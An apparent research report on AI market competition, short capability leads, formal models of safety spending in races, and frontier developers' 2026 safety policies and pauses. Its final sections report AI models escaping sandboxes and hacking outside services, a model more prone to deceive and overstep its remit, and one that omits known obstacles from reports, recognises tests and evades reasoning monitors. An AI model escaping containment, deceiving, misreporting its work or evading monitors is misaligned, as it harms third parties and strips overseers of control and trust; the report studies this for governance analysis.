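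These platforms represent a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of it, and its customers want to switch between models. The platforms' figures also exclude chatbot subscriptions. Fortune (2026) reported that among businesses that buy AI through Ramp, a corporate spending management company, only 6.1% paid for platforms that serve open models in July, up from 4.5% in January. Token counts also overstate popularity, because one long coding task can use as many tokens as hundreds of short questions. According to Mozilla, the five models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in June were all open, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together received almost half of all requests.

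### Why buyers still pay the leaders

One explanation is that the last few months of progress are worth a lot on hard tasks. Vercel's data fit this well. In July 2026, Anthropic collected 65% of all spending on the gateway for 30% of the tokens, and its average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other providers combined. DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens, but more than 80% of coding spending went to Anthropic. Lock-in can hardly explain this, since customers on the gateway can change models by editing one line of code. Open models also began to earn substantial revenue only when GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 could handle long agent tasks. Both sold for more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token, and together they account for all of the increase in open models' share of spending in July.

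Nagle and Yue present the best evidence against this explanation. They found many customers using closed models that were more expensive and scored worse on benchmarks than an open alternative. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA, compared with 67% for GPT-4.1. Qwen also did better on a coding test and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. After controlling for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones. If customers had switched whenever an open model was better and cheaper, they would have saved about $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025.

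That estimate assumes that benchmarks measure what customers need. If developers of open models train harder for public tests, as Epoch AI suspects, some of these higher-scoring models may be worse at real work. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined benchmark score, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the product around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide.

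*State of AI* (2026), a different study of OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use, and concluded that customers care little about price. But better models tend to cost more and attract more users, so comparing different models hides how many customers a developer would lose by raising the price of one model.

Products, trust and integration may also keep customers from switching. Mozilla's survey supports this for large companies but not for small ones. Among companies with more than 1,000 employees, 73% of those that adopted closed models got them into regular use, compared with 57% for open models. Among companies with 50 employees or fewer, the figures were 54% and 53%. Large companies can buy support and integration, which are easier to find for closed models. Large companies also provide much of Anthropic's revenue. More than 1,900 of its customers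 each brought in at least $1 million in the year to September 2026.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Mozilla describes an independent agent tool that beat a developer's own tool by almost 22 percentage points on a coding benchmark. Within two months, the developer had improved its tool to suit its newest model and overtaken the best independent tool. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-5.2 outscored Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests but gave users a worse experience because OpenAI's coding tool was cruder than Anthropic's.

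Customers who buy model output directly seem much less attached. US export controls made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for about three weeks in June. Once it was available again, daily use on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* had found that heavy users spread their work over more than 30 models on average and showed no loyalty to particular developers of open models. Vercel sells a service that makes switching between models easy, so its customers are a poor sample for judging lock-in elsewhere.

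Anthropic reports that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, even after counting those who left or cut back. The figure doesn't show whether customers are locked in or very satisfied, because either would produce it.

Finally, a leader that is short of chips can charge more. Bertrand competition assumes that either company can serve the whole market. A developer whose chips are already fully used gains nothing from a lower price, because it can't serve the customers it would win. Narayanan and Kapur report that SemiAnalysis expects this scarcity to keep margins high, but they regard the scarcity as temporary because companies are building more data centres and models are becoming more efficient.

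A general chip shortage fits the data badly, since it should also have stopped outside sellers from undercutting DeepSeek on its own model. A shortage at one developer is more plausible. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from about $0.50 to $1.82 in a year, which could reflect scarcity, better use of its chips, or development costs spread over more sales. Anthropic has ordered a very large amount of new computing capacity, which will help to show how much scarcity mattered. If its premium disappears when the capacity arrives, scarcity was an important cause, and if the premium survives, customers were paying for the model or the product.

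For now, capability on hard tasks explains most of the spending pattern among customers who can switch easily, while support and integration probably matter more to large companies that buy directly. Both allow a developer with a lead of only a few months to earn a great deal if it keeps renewing that lead.

### Will a few companies take the market?

The market for generative AI has opened up, though some economists expected it to concentrate. GPT-4 had a clear technical lead in September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, together had 69% of the market. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Arena, and the best model had only about a 58% chance of winning a user's vote against the fourth-ranked developer's. Korinek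 and Vipra thought the market was close to Bertrand competition, with prices that barely covered running costs.

Sixteen developers reached a fixed level, which supports the weak reading of the rising tide argument. It doesn't show that all 16 could afford to stay near the frontier, which is what worries Korinek and Vipra. Suppose customers pay M a year above the cost of running all the models, and staying at the frontier costs each developer F a year. Then at most M/F developers can break even. If M is $60 billion and F is $10 billion, the limit is six. If F triples while M only doubles, the limit falls to four. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for training frontier models has roughly tripled every year, which pushes the market towards a natural monopoly unless demand keeps up.

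Demand has more than kept up at Anthropic, where revenue grew 14-fold in a year. But Anthropic is one of the winners, and its growth may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

Korinek and Vipra also compare AI with the early internet platforms, where many companies lost money for years, most dropped out, and the survivors earned monopoly profits. They consider network effects weaker in AI, since a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. But they consider economies of scale similar, and add that the leader's own AI models may speed up its research. They suggest that rising costs had already contributed to the 2024 deals in which larger companies hired most of Inflection AI's staff and struck similar agreements with Adept and Character.ai.

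The market looks more concentrated when measured by spending than by tokens. The usual index of concentration adds up the squares of all companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Du reports that the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized companies to about five. On Vercel's platform, many developers supply the cheap tokens, and the July shares give an index of roughly 1,800 to 2,050 for tokens. Anthropic's 65% share of spending alone contributes more than 4,200 to the index for spending.

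Narayanan and Kapur expect concentration to come from somewhere else. They think competition at the frontier will continue and that selling model output will never earn back the investment. In their study of six older industries, including railways and telecoms, the companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept much of the value it created. Cloud computing was a partial exception because customers found it hard to switch providers, and advanced chipmaking was another because one company, TSMC, came close to a monopoly.

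AI developers can escape price competition by selling products that are harder to replace than a model. A system that stores a company's documents, instructions and past work becomes hard to leave even if a rival's model is just as good. An AI "digital worker", which learns how each team operates, could be harder to give up than any earlier software. Customers could also stay because they have signed long contracts or because their employees have lost the skill to work without the tool. OpenAI already earns most of its revenue from ChatGPT, but in early 2026 Anthropic still earned most of its revenue from direct access to its models. Both companies compete with Microsoft and Google, which can add AI to software that businesses already pay for.

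If this strategy works, followers could match the leader's model within months but win few of its customers. Claim 3 would then be true and the commercial part of claim 4 false. This has not happened where switching is easy, as the behaviour of Vercel's customers shows. Some of the strategies Narayanan and Kapur describe are also unproven. OpenAI's store for custom chatbots failed to create strong lock-in, and large buyers can demand the right to take their data elsewhere. If lock-in is growing, fewer of a developer's customers should leave each time a rival releases an equally good model.

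### Spending more, or waiting to copy

Short leads affect the incentive to invest in two opposite ways. If a lead brings in an extra $1 billion a month, it is worth $12 billion when it lasts a year but only $4 billion when it lasts four months. A shorter lead therefore makes expensive research less attractive and copying more attractive. But a developer that stops investing loses the customers it already has. On Vercel's gateway, 81% of July's tokens went to models added in the previous six months, so a developer that had added nothing in that time would have been competing for the other 19%.

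Among the leaders, the second effect has been stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the most recent period that Cloutier and colleagues studied, compared with every 213 days in the first. Anthropic's deals for chips, data centres and other computing capacity could cost it as much as $807 billion over ten years, according to a New York Times tally cited by Indian Express, though some of the deals are conditional. According to Mowshowitz, the company also claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital* (Nolan, 2025) reports how the analyst Benedict Evans described the likely result in May 2025. He said that if models are interchangeable, a developer's main protection is its ability to keep raising money.

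A follower that waits spends less, because the compute needed to reach a known level of capability falls quickly, but it also earns less. DeepSeek processed a quarter of the gateway's tokens in July but hardly increased its share of spending. Moonshot came closer to the frontier with Kimi K3 and quadrupled its share in a month, though only to 2.3%. A follower that wants to earn much from its models therefore has a reason to buy more compute and shorten its lag.

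Some followers don't need to earn much from their models. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta could give Llama away because its revenue came from advertising, and Mozilla links the release of Chinese models to industrial policy. These developers can sensibly keep waiting and copying for years, as long as someone else keeps paying to advance the frontier.

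## Models of safety spending in a race

A developer with a four-month lead can spend up to four months on extra testing without losing first place. If its lead shrinks to a few weeks, the same testing lets a rival overtake it. Formal models of this choice give different results for how dangerous short leads are, mainly because they are built on different assumptions about what the loser stands to lose and what a developer gives up for safety.

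### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams that race to build the first very powerful AI. Any team can speed up by skimping on precautions. The model has these variables:

- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- s is the safety level the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
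- c − s is the team's score. The team with the highest score finishes first, and only its AI matters.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success.

The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts all the teams equally. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Teams don't care which of them wins safely if e = 0, while a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

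Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher by Δ. The laggard can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the laggard has no reason to undercut it:

s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

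For example, let the leader's capability be 1.4, the laggard's 1.0 and enmity 0.8. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The laggard could win only with a safety level just below 0.1, which would give it an expected payoff of almost 0.1, and it can expect 0.1 by conceding. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.2, which would give it a higher expected payoff than the 0.12 it would get by conceding.

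If the laggard's capability rises to 1.2, the lead falls to 0.2, the leader's safety level drops to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%, even though the leader's capability has not changed.

The formula includes the difference in capability between the teams, but not their absolute levels. If shared progress raises both teams' capability equally and safety costs as much as before, the leader takes the same precautions. The weak reading of the rising tide argument, in which levels rise but the gap stays constant, therefore gives no reason to expect less safety in this model, although the strong reading does.

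The formula also depends on enmity (e), which is how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster. For a company, losing some customers for a few months is nowhere near as bad as a catastrophe. If e were only 0.05, a lead of 0.05 would be enough for complete safety. If e were 0.5, the same lead would give a safety level of only 0.1. Enmity could be that high for a company that would bear only a small part of the disaster's damage, which is plausible because a company can't lose more than everything it owns, however much it harms others.

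### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster over all possible capabilities. Their formulas give the following risks when μ is 2, meaning that capability can vary by twice as much as a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
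|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. Adding teams usually increases it. When all capabilities are known, the risk rises because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

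Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams but 1.3% with five. Here only teams with low capability take risks, and the most capable of five teams rarely has low capability.

Ignorance is safest in this model because teams can't tell when they are in a close race. But knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when they are private. AI developers are somewhere between these two cases, since they can learn a lot from benchmarks about rivals' released models but nothing about their unreleased ones.

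### When the better team can lose

In *Racing to the Precipice*, even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k is a team's capability minus its safety level, team 1 wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)],

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A team that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 5, and 98% when m is 20. As m approaches infinity, the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

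Teams gain less from cutting corners when luck matters more, so less decisive races are usually safer. Luck also changes the effect of information. When two teams learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners if they find they are close. In the paper's main example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer below that.

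Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on nuclear fission. As the uncertainty fell, secrecy and risk-taking increased. This fits the model, but the scientists may instead have changed their behaviour because a world war had begun.

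They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one. This describes most new language models, which suggests that a developer with a small advantage can be fairly confident of reaching the next level of capability first. Competition for customers is less decisive, since many buyers have stayed with closed models even when cheaper open ones scored better. The pressure to cut corners may therefore be stronger in research than in sales.

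A further change is important for AI, where several developers release models and any of them could do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the winner determine a share γ of overall safety and the loser the rest. When neither team knows its own capability, the safety level they choose is proportional to

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e).

With enmity of 0.9, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 reduces this by 45%. Each team still loses as much speed to its precautions but has less influence on whether a disaster happens. A model in which only the winner matters will therefore underestimate the risk if followers soon release dangerous systems of their own.

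The paper also considers players that differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. A careful player chooses less safety when facing a careless rival than when facing another careful one, so one reckless developer can lower safety standards at others.

### When catching up makes a laggard more careful

A smaller gap can also reduce risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can use a new technology immediately or wait until they have learned to reduce its dangers. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is closer to the leader, the laggard uses the technology before it understands it well. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

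In this model, a state can learn to use a technology more safely as the race goes on, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* its capability is fixed and it gives up some of it for safety. A laggard that has caught up no longer needs to take extreme risks to have a chance of winning.

In this model, the effect of a leaked method or a released AI system depends on who gets it. It could dissuade a hostile competitor from taking a dangerous shortcut, but it could also bring a competitor that had given up back into the race. The model describes states seeking a strategic advantage, so the high-enmity case fits the United States and China better than two companies selling chatbots.

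### Spreading capability and spreading safety methods

Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that safety methods stay the same during the race. In practice, developers can learn from one another how to build stronger systems and also how to make systems safer, and these have different effects on the leader's choice. To see this, measure the lead in months, L, and let D be the number of months by which complete safety delays a developer. The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* then becomes

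s = L / (D · e).

When capability spreads to followers, L falls and so does the leader's safety level. When safety methods improve and spread, D falls and the safety level rises. The table gives the leader's safety level at an enmity of 0.8, using invented delays. Four months is roughly the lag that several studies found for the best open-weight developers, and seven weeks is the median time that models held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

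| Lead | Complete safety takes 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 months | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 7 weeks | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

A leader whose lead shrinks from four months to seven weeks can thus be safer than before if the delay falls from twelve months to three. Judging whether fast diffusion is dangerous requires comparing how quickly safety and capability knowledge spread. Some methods improve both safety and capability. For example, a technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably makes them safer and more useful, so followers have a commercial reason to copy it.

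Making safety easier to achieve may also lead developers to take more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Trager and four colleagues in which all developers learn a new safety method. They can use it to get the same performance with less risk, or they can build a more powerful system and accept the old level of risk. Competition pushes them towards the more powerful system, which can cancel the whole safety benefit. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes.

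In extreme cases, a new safety method makes a disaster more likely than if nobody had discovered it. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions about the method and how the winner of the race is determined. Usually, the method helps, but less than its inventors hoped.

Risk compensation disappears when developers are already at the limit of the performance they can achieve, because they gain nothing by taking more risk. Safety research may therefore do the most good when developers are careless. If they have held back their most powerful systems out of caution, a small improvement in safety may persuade them to deploy those systems, and only a large one is sure to make the world safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a similar conclusion about states that have refrained from using their riskiest technologies.

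A variation on the two-team example shows why a leader might want to keep a safety method to itself. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level was 0.25. If a new method halves the cost of safety for the leader alone, that level rises to 0.67. If the laggard gets the method too, it rises only to 0.5, because the laggard can now win with a safer system and so has more reason to try, which makes the leader hurry more to stay ahead. But this calculation counts only the winner's system. A follower that releases its own model after the race, when it gains nothing by hurrying, would probably be safer if it knew the method.

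### When followers arrive quickly whatever the leader does

The calculations with L and D kept enmity constant, but fast followers can also make winning less valuable. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that being first is not always an advantage. Companies that enter a market later can benefit from the leader's research, learn from its mistakes with customers and wait until regulations are clearer. If being first is worth little, developers have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

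How much this helps depends on whether the loser's losses end when it catches up. Return to the leader with a lead of 0.4, enmity of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5, and halve its lead:

- If all the losses last only as long as the lead, enmity also halves, to 0.4. The leader's safety level stays at 0.5.
- If half of the original enmity reflects permanent losses, it falls only to 0.6 and the safety level drops to 0.33.
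- If all the losses are permanent, enmity stays at 0.8 and the safety level drops to 0.25.

Short leads reduce safety to the extent that losing has lasting consequences. For example, customers might be unwilling to switch back, a state might gain a military advantage that its rival can't undo, or a leader might use its AI to speed up its own research. Without such consequences, a shorter lead equally reduces the time for precautions and the motive for skipping them. Leading developers' revenue has kept growing despite their short leads, so there is still a reward for staying near the front.

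A leader also loses less by delaying if its rivals copy it. In the formal race models, the laggard's capability does not depend on what the leader releases. But if a follower gets half of its progress from the leader's AI models, a leader that postpones a release by two months for testing may lose only about one month of its lead. This effect is small among the leading closed developers, because they seem to make most of their progress independently.

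### Races with many rounds

AI developers release a series of models and earn money from each. Askell and colleagues therefore think AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but never reach a finish line. Companies have a reason to hurry when the gap between them is small, but a leader that is far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that combines repeated rewards with a final prize. Developers share a benefit b in each of W rounds and compete for a much larger prize B at the end. Safe developers pay a cost c per round. Unsafe developers save that cost and work v times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out all their gains. Developers tend to imitate whichever strategy has been more successful, instead of calculating the best response to their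 rivals.

If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Suppose v = 1.5 and p = 0.6. Measured as a share of the prize and adjusted for speed, the payoffs are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but two unsafe developers get 0.3 each, when they would get 0.5 each if both were safe. Han and colleagues show that developers as a group are better off safe when p is above 1 − 1/v, which is 0.33 here. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 0.78. Between those values, developers drift into unsafe behaviour that harms them all. More competitors widen this range, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

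If the race is long, the regular benefits matter more than the distant prize, and safe behaviour usually wins. Monitoring then has a large effect, because in the model an unsafe developer that is found out earns nothing in that round. With the paper's values of b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5, and leaving out the final prize, consistently safe developers have the advantage only if p is above about 0.64 when nobody checks. With a 50% chance of detection in each round, they have the advantage even if p is zero. In a short race, one round's income is trivial compared with the prize, so such detection hardly deters anyone.

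Commercial AI resembles the long race, since developers earn revenue from every generation of models. But a developer has the incentives of the short race if it expects AI to start improving itself soon and thinks the first to get there will stay ahead permanently. Believing in a finishing line is enough to change its behaviour, even if none exists. Han and colleagues note that rhetoric about how close the finishing line is might strongly affect the race.

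The paper also concludes that governments should sometimes encourage more risk-taking in a long race, because developers can be too cautious when setbacks are unlikely. This conclusion does not carry over easily to dangerous AI. The paper measures welfare by the benefits that developers receive, and even when it models wider damage, the damage falls only on the competitors. Counting harm to everybody else would strengthen the case for caution. The model also allows only safe or unsafe habits to spread between developers, so it can't show directly what happens when a follower copies the leader's latest system.

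### Costs of safety other than delay

Most of these models treat safety as lost speed, but safety also costs money. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarizes a model by Trager, Emery-Xu and a co-author in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance. A rich leader could then hire more testers and run more tests at the same time, improving safety without much delay. A short lead would be less of a problem for that leader than for a poorer developer, although money spent on safety still couldn't be spent on performance.

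*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that government subsidies for the most careful developers do not reliably improve safety when those developers are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

Safety can also earn money. Askell and colleagues list lost sales, damaged reputations, lawsuits and new regulations among the consequences of selling an unsafe product. A developer that takes these risks seriously has a reason to be careful even with a rival close behind. Askell and colleagues doubt that these incentives are strong enough in AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

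They therefore look at what would help competitors agree to be careful together, such as trust between them and large losses for everyone if nobody is careful. How fast followers catch up directly affects two of the conditions they identify. The first is that a developer should lose little by being careful when its rivals are not. Short leads make this harder to satisfy, because a company can lose first place if it alone is careful for a few weeks. The second is that a developer should gain little by breaking the agreement. Short leads help here, because rivals would soon catch up with a company that cheated.

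## What developers did about safety with rivals close behind

The race models predict that a developer with a rival close behind usually takes fewer precautions, and that one careless developer can lower standards at the others. OpenAI and Anthropic take the second prediction seriously enough to have written clauses about their rivals into their safety policies. Yet in 2026 both companies delayed training or releases while competitors were only weeks or months behind.

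### Commitments that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that each one requires. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says that OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably compared with the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework came out.

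The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because a careless rival makes it easier to meet. Suppose a rival already sells a model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards, many of the attackers who benefit could have used the rival's model anyway, so the overall risk rises less than it would have without that model. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum, but a low one if the rival has almost no safeguards.

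Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the original Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. An appendix now lists three commitments that depend on competitors, currently as worded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

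| Developer | Situation | What the developer says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a "significant lead" |
| Anthropic | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
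| Anthropic | A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly adjust its requirements, under the conditions above |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The first commitment is the closest to the old pledge, but it doesn't define a significant lead in weeks or months. By Epoch AI's count, models have held first place for a median of seven weeks. If that is too short to be significant, the commitment will rarely apply.

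None of the three commitments requires a delay when several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. This is the most dangerous situation in the race models, and short leads make it likely. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, and that it revised the text in April to make clear that it remains free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic, 2026). But competitors can't rely on that freedom as they could on a promise to pause.

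One of the people responsible for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post says Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy was unconvinced, writing that the old text clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, so moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change.

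As GovAI explains, the old pledge also gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because that finding could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The closer its rivals were, the more ground it would lose by pausing, and the stronger this incentive became. A weaker pledge could therefore lead to more honest risk reports, but it gives up the automatic pause.

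Google DeepMind reasons similarly about rivals. It called the security of AI systems a "collective-action problem" because one company's measures are worth much less if others don't adopt them (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1*, from April 2026, says that certain measures will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Unlike OpenAI's clause, that passage doesn't say that Google DeepMind might lower its own requirements.

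### The pauses and delays of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, along with four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued.

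A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

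OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. She said it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead.

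Anthropic held back earlier in development. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, that the company had postponed pre-training its next model until at least January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

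The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so we can convert each delay into the progress a leading developer would normally make in that time. We assume that all progress stopped during each delay, so the resulting figures are probably too high.

| Delay | Length | Equivalent on the index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, summer | 2 weeks | 0.6 points |
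| OpenAI's pause in frontier training, September | 11 days | 0.5 points |
| From GPT-6.1 Astra's planned release to GPT-6.2 Astra's | 17 to 47 days | 0.7 to 1.9 points |
| Anthropic's delay in pre-training | at least 6 weeks | at least 1.7 points |

None of the five models that took the lead between December 2025 and April 2026 beat the previous leader by more than 1.7 points. A developer could therefore lose first place through a six-week delay, though by a margin too small for the index to measure reliably. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

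OpenAI's new monitoring has a continuing cost. The company estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it watches. In the extreme case where a developer spent its whole budget on such work, the same money would buy only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much of it. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the theory section's example, this puts the developer behind by

ln 1.2 / ln 15 = 0.067 years,

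or about three and a half weeks. The lag would not grow from year to year, because the developer's compute would still increase at the same rate. OpenAI's actual lag from monitoring should be smaller, since pre-training and work without tools don't need it.

Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Franzen reported that it had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. OpenAI had no newer flagship for another 25 days. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan website.

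OpenAI's position does not seem to have suffered much. The company said GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

It is less clear how much the delay improved safety. According to OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, as Jain's description suggests, OpenAI mostly returned to its earlier standard with a more capable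 model. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow.

A developer can also withhold a model from the public and keep using it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios report based on interviews with more than two dozen people, who described unreleased models at both companies that were better at mathematics, science and AI research than anything on sale, but harder to control. One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the laboratories. That would reduce sales but not necessarily slow research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model in-house does not remove the risk. Anthropic's delay in pre-training is a stronger restraint because it postpones the next model itself.

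### Other reasons for holding back

These cases contradict the simplest version of the race argument, in which a developer with close rivals never slows down. They fit the formal models better, because a leader in those models still takes some precautions. By early December, none of the delays in the table had lasted more than seven weeks, the median time that models held first place. A developer willing to delay for as long as its lead lasted, but no longer, would behave this way.

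The repairs may also simply have taken that long. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said research would wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Amodei has said he will extend Anthropic's delay if he is not satisfied with its progress by January. A long extension while rivals release stronger models would be much better evidence of restraint than anything either company did in 2026.

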